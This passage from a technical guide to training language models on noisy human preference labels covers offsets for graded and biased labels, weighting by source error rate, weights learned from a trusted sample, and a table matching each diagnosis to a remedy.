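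The offset follows from the Bradley-Terry model if labellers report how strong their preference is. Suppose they record "much better" when the gap they perceive exceeds γ, and "slightly better" when it is between 0 and γ. The perceived gap is the true gap Δ plus a logistic error, so with τ = 1,

P(much better) = σ(Δ − γ),  P(slightly better) = σ(Δ) − σ(Δ − γ).

Replacing Δ with βh and taking the negative logarithm of the first expression gives the loss with an offset. The second expression is largest at Δ = γ/2, so a "slightly better" label stops increasing h once βh reaches γ/2, even if the pair has only one label. With γ = 2 and β = 0.1, that happens at h = 10. This is an ordered logit model, and it limits how far a weak preference can increase h, which plain DPO does not.

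The boundary γ may need to vary by labeller, like the confidence thresholds in the summarisation study. A team can avoid the scale by asking labellers which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference in pair A is stronger than the one in pair B, the loss −log σ(βh_A − βh_B) pushes A's margin above B's. However, the labeller has to read four responses for each judgement.

An offset can also correct a bias whose direction is known. In the earlier example, labellers overrated the longer answer by 1, so the better, shorter answer won only 35% of the time. Using −log σ(βh − 1) when the chosen answer is shorter and −log σ(βh + 1) when it is longer restores the true gap of 0.4. The padding test described earlier can measure the bias: if 73% of labellers prefer a padded answer to an equally good original, the bias is about 1. FA-DPO cannot make this correction because its length features record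 how much two responses differ in length but not which is longer, so it can only discount the affected pairs.

### Filtering and weighting the data

How well filtering separates bad labels from good ones depends partly on the training loss. After adding flips to the summarisation data, Liang and colleagues looked at the fifth of pairs with the highest loss. Flipped labels made up about 34% of that group under DPO's loss and 60% under ROPO's, so even the better filter discarded two correct labels for every three wrong ones.

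A team that knows each source's flip rate η can keep every pair and weight it by source. Early in training, when h is near zero, the exact loss implies a weight of 1 − 2η because its gradient is 1 − 2η times DPO's. A source with 10% flips gets a weight of 0.8, and one with 40% flips gets 0.2. The unbiased loss instead gives noisier sources more influence. Its gradient at h = 0 is 1/(1 − 2η) times DPO's, so a source with 40% flips gets five times the influence of a clean one. A team that uses the unbiased loss on mixed sources should multiply each pair's loss by (1 − 2η)², which restores the weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

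#### Learning the weights from a trusted sample

When the error rates are unknown, a small set of trusted labels can take their place. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the training-pair weights that give a reward model the lowest loss on such a target set. The method trains the model for a while, calculates how the target loss would change if each training pair had counted slightly more, adjusts the weights and continues training. The training loss is still the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

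The main training set contains about 155,000 human preferences from Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. The target set for science, mathematics and coding questions had 6,796 pairs, and the test set was a separate set of the same size. Weighting lowered the test loss of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. In a comparison with methods that keep only the most useful pairs, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, while the best of the other methods reached 0.619.

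Weighting also made synthetic labels useful. An unweighted reward model trained on 45,000 human labels and 110,000 labels from Gemini did worse than one trained on the human labels alone. With learned weights, the model trained on the mixture did better than a model trained on either source alone. When Driss and colleagues added votes that Arena had flagged as bot-generated or adversarial, the weights restored performance in almost all cases.

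The search requires several full training runs, but a team can do it on a small model because weights learned at 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A simpler version predicts each weight from a text embedding of the pair, so it can weight new pairs without another search. At every budget tested, using 250 trusted labels to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all the trusted labels.

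A pair may receive a low learned weight because it is irrelevant to the target domain, even if its label is correct. Any bias in the target set also passes into the weights. The results concern reward models, so they do not show how much a language model trained with those rewards would improve. Because the weights have no fixed total, they can also change the overall size of the updates. Shuffling the learned weights among the pairs would show how much of the gain depends on which pairs receive them.

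### From diagnosis to remedy

Before choosing a remedy, a team should check a few hundred labels from each source against trusted answers, including pairs with an obvious answer.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Remedy with β fixed | What changing β would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a known rate | Obvious pairs are wrong equally often, whatever their content | Exact loss with a slightly low estimate of the rate; label smoothing if the model memorises single labels | Correct the margin for only one size of gap |
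| Random flips at an unknown rate | Obvious pairs are wrong, but there are too few checked labels to estimate how often | Dr. DPO, or ROPO if few preferences are truly divided | The same, without knowing how far to go |
| Content-dependent flips | The error rate changes with length, topic or format | A flip rate for each group of pairs, or FA-DPO if its features predict errors in the checked sample | Rescale the errors along with everything else |
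| Bias in a known direction | Labellers prefer padded or flattering versions | An offset measured in a separate test | Weaken or strengthen the bias without removing it |
| Differing strength of preference | Labellers give graded answers consistently | Ordered logit loss | Strengthen a pair early or late in training, but not both |
| Poor sources | Some sources are wrong much more often | A weight of 1 − 2η, or learned weights | Imitate a weight in a short run |
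| Differing noise scale | One group is less consistent on equally close pairs, but reliable on obvious ones | None needed | Correct the margin, with β = λ/τ |

Changing β is the better tool only for the last diagnosis, where β = λ/τ is the exact correction for every size of gap.

If labels from one group have both a larger noise scale and some flips, a single loss can handle both:

−log[(1 − η)σ(λh/τ) + ησ(−λh/τ)].

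As before, λ is the KL penalty that the developer wants to apply to true reward.
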